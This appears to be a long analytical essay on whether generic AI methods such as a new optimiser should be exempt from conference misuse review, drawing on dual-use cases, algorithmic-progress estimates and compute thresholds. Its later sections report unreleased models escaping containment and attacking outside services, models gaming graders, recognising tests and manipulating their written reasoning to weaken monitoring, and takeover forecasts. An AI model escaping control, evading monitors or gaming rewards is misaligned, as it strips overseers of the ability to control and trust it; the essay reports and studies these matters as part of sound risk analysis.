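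Authors who must name a harm also tend to name the same ones. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) examined 231 statements from NeurIPS 2021 papers and found that a small set of malicious uses, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, came up repeatedly. Much graver ones, such as biochemical weapons, were mentioned less often. To be useful, a named harm should identify who might do what, and how this particular result would make it easier. A reviewer can be that specific about an image generator, but can say only that an optimiser would help with anything a model can do.

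Discussing the possible applications of a general method can still be useful. An ethics reviewer quoted by Liu and colleagues called one paper a "very 'upstream' methodological contribution" and accepted that concerns would arise more naturally in later, applied work. The reviewer still thought the paper would have been better with some discussion of possible applications, which is a modest request that doesn't require predicting a particular crime.

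The last question, about safeguards, determines what a reviewer can do after finding a risk. For software that biologists use to design proteins and other molecules, NTI's *Risky Business* suggests screening users' requests and limiting access to legitimate users. Both measures control how people use a finished tool. Nobody can build a similar check into an optimiser, because the gradients it receives don't reveal what the developer intends.

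### From an optimiser to a list of poisons

The table applies the five questions to six results, ordered roughly from most general to most specific. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Result | Steps to harm | Harmful against ordinary gains | What a misuser must add | Can a reviewer name the harm? | Can a safeguard target it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Many | About equal | Data, compute, skill, a purpose | No | No |
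| Transformer | Many | About equal | Data, compute, skill, a purpose | Hardly, when it was new | No |
| Training from human feedback | Several | Depends on what the raters prefer | A trained model, judgements, compute | In outline | No, but it can help to make safeguards |
| Trained image generator | One or two | Probably similar | A request, perhaps a photograph | Yes, deepfakes | Yes, while the provider keeps the weights |
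| Trained protein model | Several, mostly in a laboratory | Unknown, varies by task | Biological skill, equipment, materials | Yes, by type | In part |
| List of highly toxic molecules | Several, in a laboratory | Almost all harmful | Chemical skill, equipment, materials | Yes | Yes, by keeping it private |

The transformer is nearly as general as the optimiser, although an architecture can suit some kinds of data better than others. When the transformer was new, in 2017, a reviewer could perhaps have asked about misleading machine-written text, but it would have been unreasonable to expect the reviewer to foresee both chatbots and protein design.

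Training from human feedback is harder to classify, because the raters' judgements determine which behaviour it encourages. Developers often use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, which gives misusers less help. One paper in Liu and colleagues' sample proposed human preference data as a way to reduce the risk from trained agents. But the technique also makes models better at following instructions, which is useful to misusers.

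The balance of gains alone isn't enough to separate general methods from specific capabilities. A better image generator probably improves honest illustrations about as much as fake photographs, so its balance may be close to the optimiser's. The generator differs from the optimiser because a misuser has to add little to it to cause harm, and because both the harm and possible safeguards are easy to identify. NeurIPS also treats the two differently. In a separate checklist question, it names image generators and pre-trained language models as releases with a high risk of misuse, and tells authors to provide safeguards such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters.

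That question is about releasing models and data. If someone publishes a new method for building image generators without the weights, anyone who wants to make a deepfake with it must at least train a model first. The method is still more specific than an optimiser, because its main use is making pictures.

*Governance strategies for biological AI* (Lu and Lewis, 2025) describes two biological models that their developers have released openly. ESM3 predicts the structure and function of proteins and can design new ones. Evo 2 works with DNA sequences and can design genomes as large as a bacterium's. Such models are general tools within biology, but the worst harms they could contribute to are much easier to name than those of an optimiser.

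Anyone misusing either model would still need a laboratory, because it takes extensive follow-up work to find out whether the designs work. Lu and Lewis note that this also makes safety testing difficult, since testers can't fully assess a design on a computer, and making a dangerous one to check it creates a risk. Developers can make a model less dangerous when they build it, and can program it to refuse some requests if they keep it private. But many useful tasks look much like malicious ones, so a strict filter would also block legitimate biologists.

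The most specific result in the table is the drug-discovery model's list of candidate poisons, from a study that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022. Their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, wanted a demonstration for its talk at a Swiss arms control conference. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the list had some 40,000 highly toxic molecules, and some of the new molecules appeared more toxic than a known nerve agent also on the list. Nobody made any of the molecules. Lu and Lewis overstate the result when they describe all 40,000 as more toxic than most known agents.

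A list like this is useful almost only for causing harm, but it is still far from a weapon. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the researcher Kosal says that making such compounds and handling them safely takes sophisticated chemistry, engineering expertise and materials. This is difficult even for known chemicals, and harder for new ones whose properties nobody has studied. The study therefore showed that software could propose candidates quickly, but not that an amateur could produce a working poison.

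The same company's software is an ordinary research tool when chemists use it to look for medicines. Reviewers should therefore apply the questions to the particular method, trained model or list of outputs that someone plans to release. One project can produce all three, and each may need different precautions.

None of the questions measures how severe the harm would be, so a reviewer would have to judge that separately, as biosecurity policymakers do. A fake photograph of a celebrity can cause harm in fewer steps than a newly designed protein, but a dangerous protein might kill many people.

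### If all research is dual use

Sam Weiss Evans objects to drawing such lines. In the essay *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Evans argues that all research is inherently dual use and that biosecurity policy spends most of its effort on dangers officials already recognise. If so, new threats are most likely to appear in the areas that get the least attention. The Urbina study is a good example, because the researchers were working on medicines and their software was not on any list of dangerous pathogens.

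This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on naming the harm in advance. A reviewer could have identified the potential misuse of drug-discovery software well before 2021, but the company's own researchers had missed it. Even a careful reviewer might not have predicted the mousepox result.

Evans is mostly asking for attention to security, though, rather than a system of permits. Evans wants security to be part of scientific training, and praises a synthetic biology competition in which 6,000 students a year learn to consider a project's social context as they design it. Lists of known threats would keep a limited but essential role. Asking every scientist to think about misuse takes little effort, so a broad definition does little harm for that purpose, but it would do much more if every project had to wait for approval.

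*Google "Toaster Laser"*, a letter in the same magazine, Issues in Science and Technology, replies to a later essay that makes a similar claim. The letter notes that even a toaster can have a military application, and asks how anyone could control access to hazardous technology if all technology is dual use. Evans's argument doesn't answer that question. The two positions are compatible if every researcher gives misuse some thought and reviewers examine only the projects with a definite danger. The NeurIPS exemption is better suited to limiting review than to getting every researcher to think about misuse. Researchers are still free to do so, but few will spend much time on it if they have been told they needn't write about it.

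### Judging a strand of research

A paper can look harmless because its method doesn't work well yet. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to consider the family of models and methods likely to follow from a paper, not just the weaknesses of the current version. They give the example of research on image generation, which people later used to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

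Their other example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first released only in part. Some critics thought it wouldn't be very useful for disinformation because its text was hard to control. They were right about GPT-2, but later models soon began to give users more control by letting them specify things such as an article's title.

According to Liu and colleagues, one NeurIPS ethics reviewer wrote that the problems with a paper on image generation came entirely from its general topic, not its particular technical advance, but concluded that the paper inherited those problems by improving the state of the art. Another reviewer argued that the risk of misuse was not unique to a similar method and so was no reason to reject the paper. Authors make the same argument when they defend their work by saying that it adds no new harm to those of its field, but if every author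 in a field says this, nobody takes responsibility for the field's overall direction.

The advice to look at a whole strand of research has different effects depending on the research. For image generation, it makes the harm more definite, because later papers bring the technology closer to convincing fakes. For optimisers, it only makes the total saving larger, and that saving benefits harmful and harmless uses alike. A reviewer who looked at the whole strand of optimiser research would have a better reason to worry about the amount of progress but still couldn't name a particular harm or aim a safeguard at it.

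It is also hard to decide how wide a strand should be. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that "AI" is too broad, since knowing how to build a lie detector may have very different consequences from knowing how to build a robotic soldier. But a narrow strand can miss uses in other fields. Reviewers would have missed most of the transformer's later uses if they had judged it only as a contribution to translation, and would have been mostly guessing if they had tried to consider everything that might follow. Strands are much easier to identify afterwards, and the advice is most useful when a likely next step is already visible, as it was with GPT-2.

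### Cheap techniques and small actors

A technique that cuts everyone's costs by the same percentage can still help some people much more than others. A large company that already has plenty of compute may use the saving to train a slightly better model, while a small group may be able to do something it couldn't afford before. If harmful users are more often short of money than legitimate ones, a technically neutral method could favour them.

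Suppose that adapting a published model to a new task costs $9,000 and that a new technique cuts this to $3,000. The cost falls by a factor of 3 for everyone, so R = 1. Suppose also that 400 hospitals and 10 criminal groups could afford the old price, while 600 hospitals and 40 criminal groups can afford the new one. The number of hospitals that can afford it grows by a factor of 1.5 and the number of criminal groups by a factor of 4, so the ratio measured by users is about 2.7. These numbers are invented, and others would give the opposite result. For example, if the old price had mainly excluded small clinics, the technique would have helped medicine more than crime.

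Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who benefit most from a publication because they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new insight helps very capable teams that had almost reached it on their own, code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

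On this account, an optimiser for large training runs directly benefits developers who already train models and didn't think of the method first. A small criminal group couldn't afford such a run even at two thirds of the price, so it would benefit later, if one of those developers published the weights. By contrast, the group could immediately use a cheap method for adapting published models. Both methods are general and fit the NeurIPS exemption in spirit, and a reviewer might well be unable to name a specific harm for either. But the adaptation method leaves fewer steps and lower costs between a small group and a harmful model, so there is more reason to discuss misuse in a paper introducing it than in one introducing the optimiser.

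## How much a general improvement adds, and to whom

Training would have come to need less compute even if the university team had never published its optimiser, because other researchers keep improving methods and data. The paper adds only the difference between the compute developers need with it and what they would have needed without it. That difference depends on how quickly the field achieves reductions of the same size, and estimates of that rate vary a great deal.

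### Gains that stay constant and gains that grow

The optimiser's compute-equivalent gain is 1.5, but a method's gain can depend on the size of the run. If method A needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and method B needs C/f(C), then B's gain over A is f(C). If the optimiser's gain is 1.5 at every scale, it cuts a run of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 6.7 × 10²⁴ and a run of 10²⁰ FLOP to about 6.7 × 10¹⁹.

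Other methods save a larger proportion as runs get bigger. When developers add compute, a language model's error L tends to fall along a curve of the form

L − E = aC^(−α)

Here E is the error that would remain however much compute they used, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and α determines how fast the rest of the error falls. Suppose a new method follows the same kind of curve with coefficient b and exponent β. Setting the two errors equal gives

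f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is constant if the exponents are equal, because the power of C is then zero, and it grows with C if β is larger than α. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one fragment at a time, and 0.093 for a modern transformer. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in C multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.9. In their experiments, the gain was 7.9 at a fairly high error and 29 at a lower one, which took more compute to reach.

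### Halving every eight months

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast the field as a whole improves. It uses data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's parameter count, amount of training data and error on standard texts. It fits a formula in which error falls as parameters and data increase, and in which each parameter or piece of data counts for more in later models. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so the trends for parameters and data combine into one for compute.

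On this estimate, developers could match a model's performance with half the compute after 8.4 months, though the 95% confidence interval for that halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7× a year. At that rate, the field would take about five months to match the optimiser's saving.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive and point out that none of their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000×. Their method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Physical compute grew even more, increasing about a million-fold over the same period. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms.

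### Taking the improvements apart

Gundlach and colleagues, who have since revised their paper, tried to find out which innovations accounted for the 22,000×. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

Most components made little difference. Moving a step that rescales the numbers inside the model gave the largest gain, 1.87×. A newer way of encoding each word's position gave 1.44×, and switching learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%. AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, gave a 1.67× gain over gradient descent with momentum, and this gain seemed about the same at every scale tested.

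If the university team's optimiser beats today's usual one by 1.5×, it would be nearly as large an advance as AdamW was over the plain method. But the size of AdamW's advantage depends on tuning, and other researchers have almost closed the gap by choosing better settings for the plain method. A developer whose current optimiser is already well tuned might therefore gain less than 1.5× by switching.

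The improvements' combined gain was also smaller than expected. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, predicted a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. For four changes made since the original transformer, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues offer the analogy of putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than an original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much modern engines contribute.

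They then trained models of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, to see which gains grew with scale, and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. Based on a calculation from published formulas, the gain from changing how developers divide compute between larger models and more data also grows with scale. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla introduced this change, correcting advice from 2020 that had led developers to train models too large for their data.

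Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023, the transformer contributes 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7× and everything else about 2.6×. The total is 3,360×. Since gains multiply, their shares are easiest to compare using logarithms:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88

The two changes whose gains grow with scale therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed progress.

The total is much less certain than the small-scale measurements. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper's earlier version gave 6,930×, which Tadepalli (2026) still quotes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The reconstruction also includes a constant 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for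 each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies that put this gain at 7× or 20× and found that it grows with compute.

These are all gains in predicting text. Fogelson, who co-wrote the paper, has stressed that it measures progress by prediction error, not by performance on practical tasks, and is not offered as an explanation of broader improvements in capabilities. A method can also matter without reducing the number of calculations, for example by making a very large run less likely to break down.

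### From two months to two years

Better data may explain much of the progress attributed to algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using published recipes (choices such as architecture, optimiser and learning rate) and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better recipes gave a gain of 3.7×, while better data gave 12×. On a log scale, an optimiser with a gain of 1.5× would equal almost a third of that recipe progress. But these runs were also small, and Patel and Han think the main benefit of new recipes may have been to make much larger runs possible.

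At the other extreme, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses that software improves by about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. His estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out. Ho expects that much of the improvement comes from better data and the use of a few scale-dependent methods in larger runs. He also criticises the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, which goes about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments.

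The table converts each rate into the time the field would take to gain another 1.5×.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to gain 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes only | Published recipes, small runs | 1.24× | 23 months |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | The same, with published datasets | 1.57× | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, mostly extrapolated | 2.1× | 7 months |
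| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates, half the weight on the cost of running models | 2.5× | 5 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2 months |

A developer who only wants a cheaper model doesn't care whether the savings come from better data or a better optimiser, so the estimates that include data are more useful here. They suggest that the optimiser is worth between two and eleven months of the field's progress. Five months is a reasonable central figure, although nobody has measured it well.

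### Eight gains and three developers

Suppose that a dangerous capability appears in any model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using today's methods. A large company can afford 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a mid-sized developer 2.5 × 10²⁴ and a small one 5 × 10²³, so none of them can train such a model yet. Eight teams then publish methods that each have a gain of 1.5. If the gains multiply in full, the combined gain is 1.5⁸, or about 26.

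| Methods published | Compute needed for the capability | Who can now train the model | What the large company's budget would have been worth at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOP | Nobody | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The large company | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Four | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The mid-sized developer too | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Eight | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | All three | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

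If the eight gains fell short of their full product as much as the measured 7.9× fell short of 21.7×, they would combine to only about 9×. The capability would then still need 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too much for the small developer. If they fell short as much as the four later changes to the transformer did, they would combine to about 2×, and only the large company could train the model.

Attributing each crossing to the latest paper is misleading, because the order of publication is partly luck. If the gains multiply in full, the mid-sized developer needs all of the first four methods, because any three of them leave the requirement at 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In other cases no single paper is necessary. For example, if the small developer had 6 × 10²³ FLOP, any seven of the eight methods would be enough.

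The optimiser also weakens rules that apply only above a certain amount of compute. If a government inspected training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a developer could use the optimiser to train a model as capable as one from a 10²⁵ FLOP run with only 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and avoid inspection. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such thresholds must come down as efficiency improves, and that they would become useless if an ordinary graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

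### Who benefits

As a method improves, more people can afford a given level of performance, and each of them can get better performance for the same money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. They adapted both from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which describes what happens when models need less data. In the example, the small developer eventually reaches the dangerous capability through the access effect. By then, the performance effect lets the large company train a model that would have taken 20 times as much compute as the capability originally required.

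Large developers should therefore usually encounter new dangers before smaller developers do. Pilz and colleagues think this delay gives governments and companies time to prepare, for instance by using the best models to find security flaws before criminals with weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where people using a better model may still not find a cure for what someone made with a weaker one.

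A constant gain such as the optimiser's makes everyone's compute 1.5 times as useful, so the large company keeps its 16-to-1 advantage over the small developer. Gains that grow with scale widen the gap. With the exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured, switching both developers from the LSTM to the transformer would turn a 16-to-1 advantage into about 47 to 1, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each of their models. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have given a gain of only about 20×, less than the 32× they expect from hardware.

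Among released models, improvements other than added compute reduced the compute needed much more for weaker models than for the best ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold while improvements shared across the field gave 7.5×. But the compute needed for a modest score on a broad test of knowledge fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

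Gundlach and colleagues trained models from scratch on the same data, whereas Mertens and colleagues counted anything that helped a small model score well, including better data and learning from larger models. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. For someone with little money, imitating a better model can save far more than the optimiser does, provided somebody else has already paid to train that model.

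Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that budgets stay fixed, everyone has the same methods and nobody can use a model they didn't train. None of these assumptions holds for long. Large companies spend more each year and keep some methods private, which increases their lead, although methods can leak when staff change jobs. People who use published weights avoid the cost of training a model from scratch, as the criminals in the extortion case did.

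Small developers can also catch up on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Programs were already reading handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even the largest budgets now add almost nothing on that task. If a harmful task has a similar limit, cheaper training will eventually let many people reach that limit, and the leading developers will have no better model to defend with.

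For some dangerous tools, though, training was never the main expense. According to Pilz and colleagues, the protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3, a language model from the same year, required. Saving a third of so little compute hardly changes who can train such a model. The optimiser matters most to developers whose budgets fall just short, and much less to those who could already afford the model or are still far from being able to.

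### One paper's share

The optimiser's share of overall progress is small. As a rough illustration, Ho and colleagues put the combined growth from algorithms and physical compute between 2014 and 2023 at about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the optimiser's 1.5-fold gain is 4% of the algorithmic part and less than 2% of the whole. They estimate that the transformer made up about 20% of the algorithmic part. The optimiser paper's share of a later crime would be smaller than its share of the progress in models.

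Time is a better measure of what one paper changes. At the rate of 2.7× a year from Ho and colleagues, and assuming nobody else would have found the optimiser, a developer with a fixed budget reaches any given capability about five months sooner because of the paper. The largest developers gain less time because their budgets are also growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the biggest training runs at about 5× a year. Together the two trends give 13.5× a year, so the optimiser brings the next capability forward by less than two months for them.

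Both figures assume that the optimiser works as well in large runs as in the team's tests, which is far from certain. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gains can also grow with scale. Forethought points out that a method with a gain of 3× today might give 100× with the compute available in a few years, so researchers could badly underestimate a scale-dependent method when they publish it.

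The effect of making a model available a few months earlier depends on the kind of harm it could do. Suppose that extortion with models of a certain quality would harm 1,200 people a year from the day criminals could get one. Bringing that day forward by five months would add about 500 victims. If another team would have published the same optimiser two months later, the paper would account for at most two of those months, or about 200 victims. If the harm is a catastrophe that could happen only once, the paper might mainly reduce the time available to prepare for it. In either case the benefits also come sooner, and the hospital group would have its better diagnostic model up to five months earlier.

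## The argument that general capability gains are themselves the hazard

NeurIPS exempts generic algorithms because nobody can draw a direct path from them to a particular harm. This reasoning assumes that harm comes from particular uses. Many people who study AI risk, including the heads of some of the largest AI companies, fear that systems will become capable enough, across many skills at once, to do enormous unintended damage that nobody can stop. If they are right, a method that improves general capability deserves an exemption less than a deepfake generator does, and a reviewer who looks for a specific misuse will miss the danger.

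The case against exempting the optimiser goes like this:

1. The gravest risks from AI depend on how capable systems are overall.
2. General methods raise that level of capability, or bring it forward.
3. Safeguards improve more slowly than capability, so a level that arrives sooner arrives with weaker safeguards.
4. People who knowingly add to such a risk share a duty of restraint, even if each adds only a little.

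Restraint could mean choosing another topic, working more slowly or keeping a result private.

### Danger without a particular use

In July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment where the company was running them. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the models took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Nobody had asked the models to attack those targets. They did so by combining general skills, such as writing code, finding flaws and exchanging messages.

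Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group of agents, no better behaved than these, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), adds in *An Alien Mind* that a system can be very dangerous if it exceeds people at enough things, even if not at everything. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (November 2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. These people know the systems unusually well, but their warnings are forecasts.

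One objection is that "overall capability" may not be a single quantity. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a measure, it is hard to say how much a method adds to the danger, but the danger could still be real, just as people could tell that some days were hotter than others before thermometers existed.

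A better objection is that capability is only part of the problem. Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models. The July models were dangerous because they were both capable and badly behaved, and an equally capable model that respected its limits would have stayed where it was. An optimiser makes capable models cheaper to train, but whether that makes the world more dangerous depends on how those models behave.

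### Gains that help to find more gains

At the rates of progress in the previous section, the optimiser would bring a given capability forward by less than two months for the largest developers, whose models worry Amodei and Pachocki most. Pachocki also thinks that computing power has driven most progress, and that new algorithms are largely discoveries researchers make along the way, usually where they have plenty of compute. If so, a small university team is unlikely to produce anything decisive.

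That could change as AI takes over more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the increase is very large. Fist and Khan report that in a long-running Anthropic experiment, the company's models now do much better than people, given the same time, at speeding up model training, which is the same sort of work as inventing an optimiser. They also cite a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI does over 99% of such research tasks by 2032.

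The effect on progress depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose that the field takes five months to find its next gain of 1.5×, and that each gain multiplies the time needed for the following one by r. Finding n gains then takes

T = 5 × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months

or simply 5n months if r = 1. Eight gains take 40 months at a steady rate. If r = 0.8, because better models make better researchers, they take about 21 months. If r = 1.1, because the easy ideas run out, they take about 57. With r fixed at 0.8, even an endless series of gains would take only 25 months, which is impossible, so a shortage of chips or something else would have to slow it down eventually.

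Nobody knows the value of r. Fist and Khan think limits on compute or diminishing returns could keep progress at its current rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures up to April, but attributed the acceleration to models that reason at length before answering. Amodei believes progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build AI.

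Automation can make the optimiser paper matter less or more. If Claude would have found the same method a few weeks later, the paper changes almost nothing. But if r is below 1, an early gain also speeds up every later gain, so its effect is larger than the saving in compute suggests.

### Safeguards that fall behind

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for when safety measures and laws can't keep up with capabilities. It notes that the American and British government institutes then tested models only before public release and could not track those that companies used internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

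As a safeguard, OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Training rewards the result and leaves the reasoning alone, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which trainers do have to supervise, and they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the main round of training on text, also lets models do more without writing anything down. An optimiser that improves pretraining could therefore weaken this safeguard directly and also leave less time to replace it.

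The usual reply is that safety research needs capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because trying to solve alignment (getting AI to do what people want) with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Capable models can also do some of the research. Fist and Khan describe a safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI.

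Both sides could be right, depending on the size of each effect. Suppose that a dangerous capability is 18 months away and adequate safeguards are 24 months away, a gap of 6 months. A new method brings the capability forward to 16 months. If it does nothing for safety research, the gap grows to 8 months. If it also gives safety researchers better models and cheaper experiments, so that they finish in 21 months, the gap shrinks to 5 months. Even when safeguards lag, then, a general method adds to the hazard only if it speeds up the capability by more months than it speeds up the safeguards.

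Amodei's reason for rejecting the 2023 pause now favours restraint, because researchers already have models worth studying. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well, and thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Another increase in capability therefore adds less to safety work than it did three years ago, while the danger has grown.

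### The dispute over human feedback

The longest argument about how a general method affects safety is over training from human feedback, in which raters' preferences shape a model's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, hoping to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI later used the technique to train ChatGPT, whose success brought a great deal of money and talent into the field.

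Critics concluded that safety researchers had made AI more profitable and hastened the danger they feared. Some added that the method hides problems, because a model that has learned to earn high ratings may only look well behaved.

Christiano defended the early work on training models with human feedback in January 2023. He argued that human feedback was the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and that researchers needed a working version before they could make much progress on harder problems, such as judging actions too complicated for people to evaluate. He thought the work had little effect on the pace of progress, since developers could have achieved nearly as much by training models to imitate good answers. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, making the eventual change more abrupt. But he did not claim that all later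 research on human feedback was good for safety.

His opponents had the better evidence on money, because investment visibly grew after ChatGPT, but it is much harder to tell how much of that investment depended on human feedback. A chatbot trained only on good examples might have caused nearly the same excitement a few months later, and there is no way to test this. On safety, Pachocki still cites human feedback as a great example of alignment progress that was "very intertwined" with general progress. Christiano recently warned of a related problem, that training rewards high scores instead of real help and models are learning to game the grading.

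Researchers developed training from human feedback to make AI safer, but it may well have done more to speed up the industry than the optimiser, whose inventors only want to make AI cheaper. An author's purpose is therefore a poor guide to how much a method adds to overall capability.

### A search for AI's gain-of-function research

Researchers and amateurs who discuss AI risk on online forums have tried to identify an AI equivalent of gain-of-function research. One early proposal counted only research that produced abilities no sane person would want an AI to have, such as knowing whether it is in a test or in real use, and excluded research that produced abilities people want, such as recognising a cat. A respondent pointed out that biologists who worry about gain-of-function research are concerned with particular functions, such as transmissibility, and don't object when a bacterium gains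 the ability to make insulin. By analogy, AI researchers should list the functions that are dangerous to develop, such as finding unknown security flaws.

Neither definition would cover the optimiser, since its designers give no model a specific function. But general progress can produce unwanted functions as a by-product. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects the next improvements in pretraining to make models better at recognising when developers are training or testing them. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Recognising training or testing is the forum's own example of an ability that nobody should want. A rule that covers only researchers who set out to create this ability will miss most of the work that produces it.

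Some safety researchers deliberately build deceptive or disobedient models to learn how to detect them. In a separate forum argument, a critic of Christiano's 2023 essay compared their justifications to those of virologists who strengthen viruses. Christiano answered that a weak model trained to outwit a weak supervisor can't escape and take over anything, while a demonstration of the problem would be very valuable. He accepted that some experiments carry real risks, such as training a model further to see how close it is to a dangerous ability. He thought outside oversight was reasonable because people become attached to their work, and those least worried about a risk are the most likely to take it.

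That kind of oversight suits a specific experiment, where a reviewer can ask how capable the model is and where it will run. The optimiser's authors could answer both questions truthfully about their own small test models, but the reviewer would learn nothing about the systems that other people will train with the optimiser.

### Who should hold back

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Another public appeal that year asked individual researchers to stop work whose direct purpose was to push the limits of AI capability. It made an exception for alignment researchers whose work sometimes advanced capability as a side effect.

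Another forum user objected that hardly anyone would consider themselves the villain, so everyone would claim the exception. The reply was that some would, but others would still be moved to stop. Under the exception, the university team would violate the request if it published its optimiser as a way to make training cheaper, but a safety group that published the same code after developing it for its own experiments might not. This distinction may be fair to the authors, but the code poses the same risk to everyone else in both cases.

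The more practical objection is that one person's restraint achieves nothing while others carry on. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. By June 2026 OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

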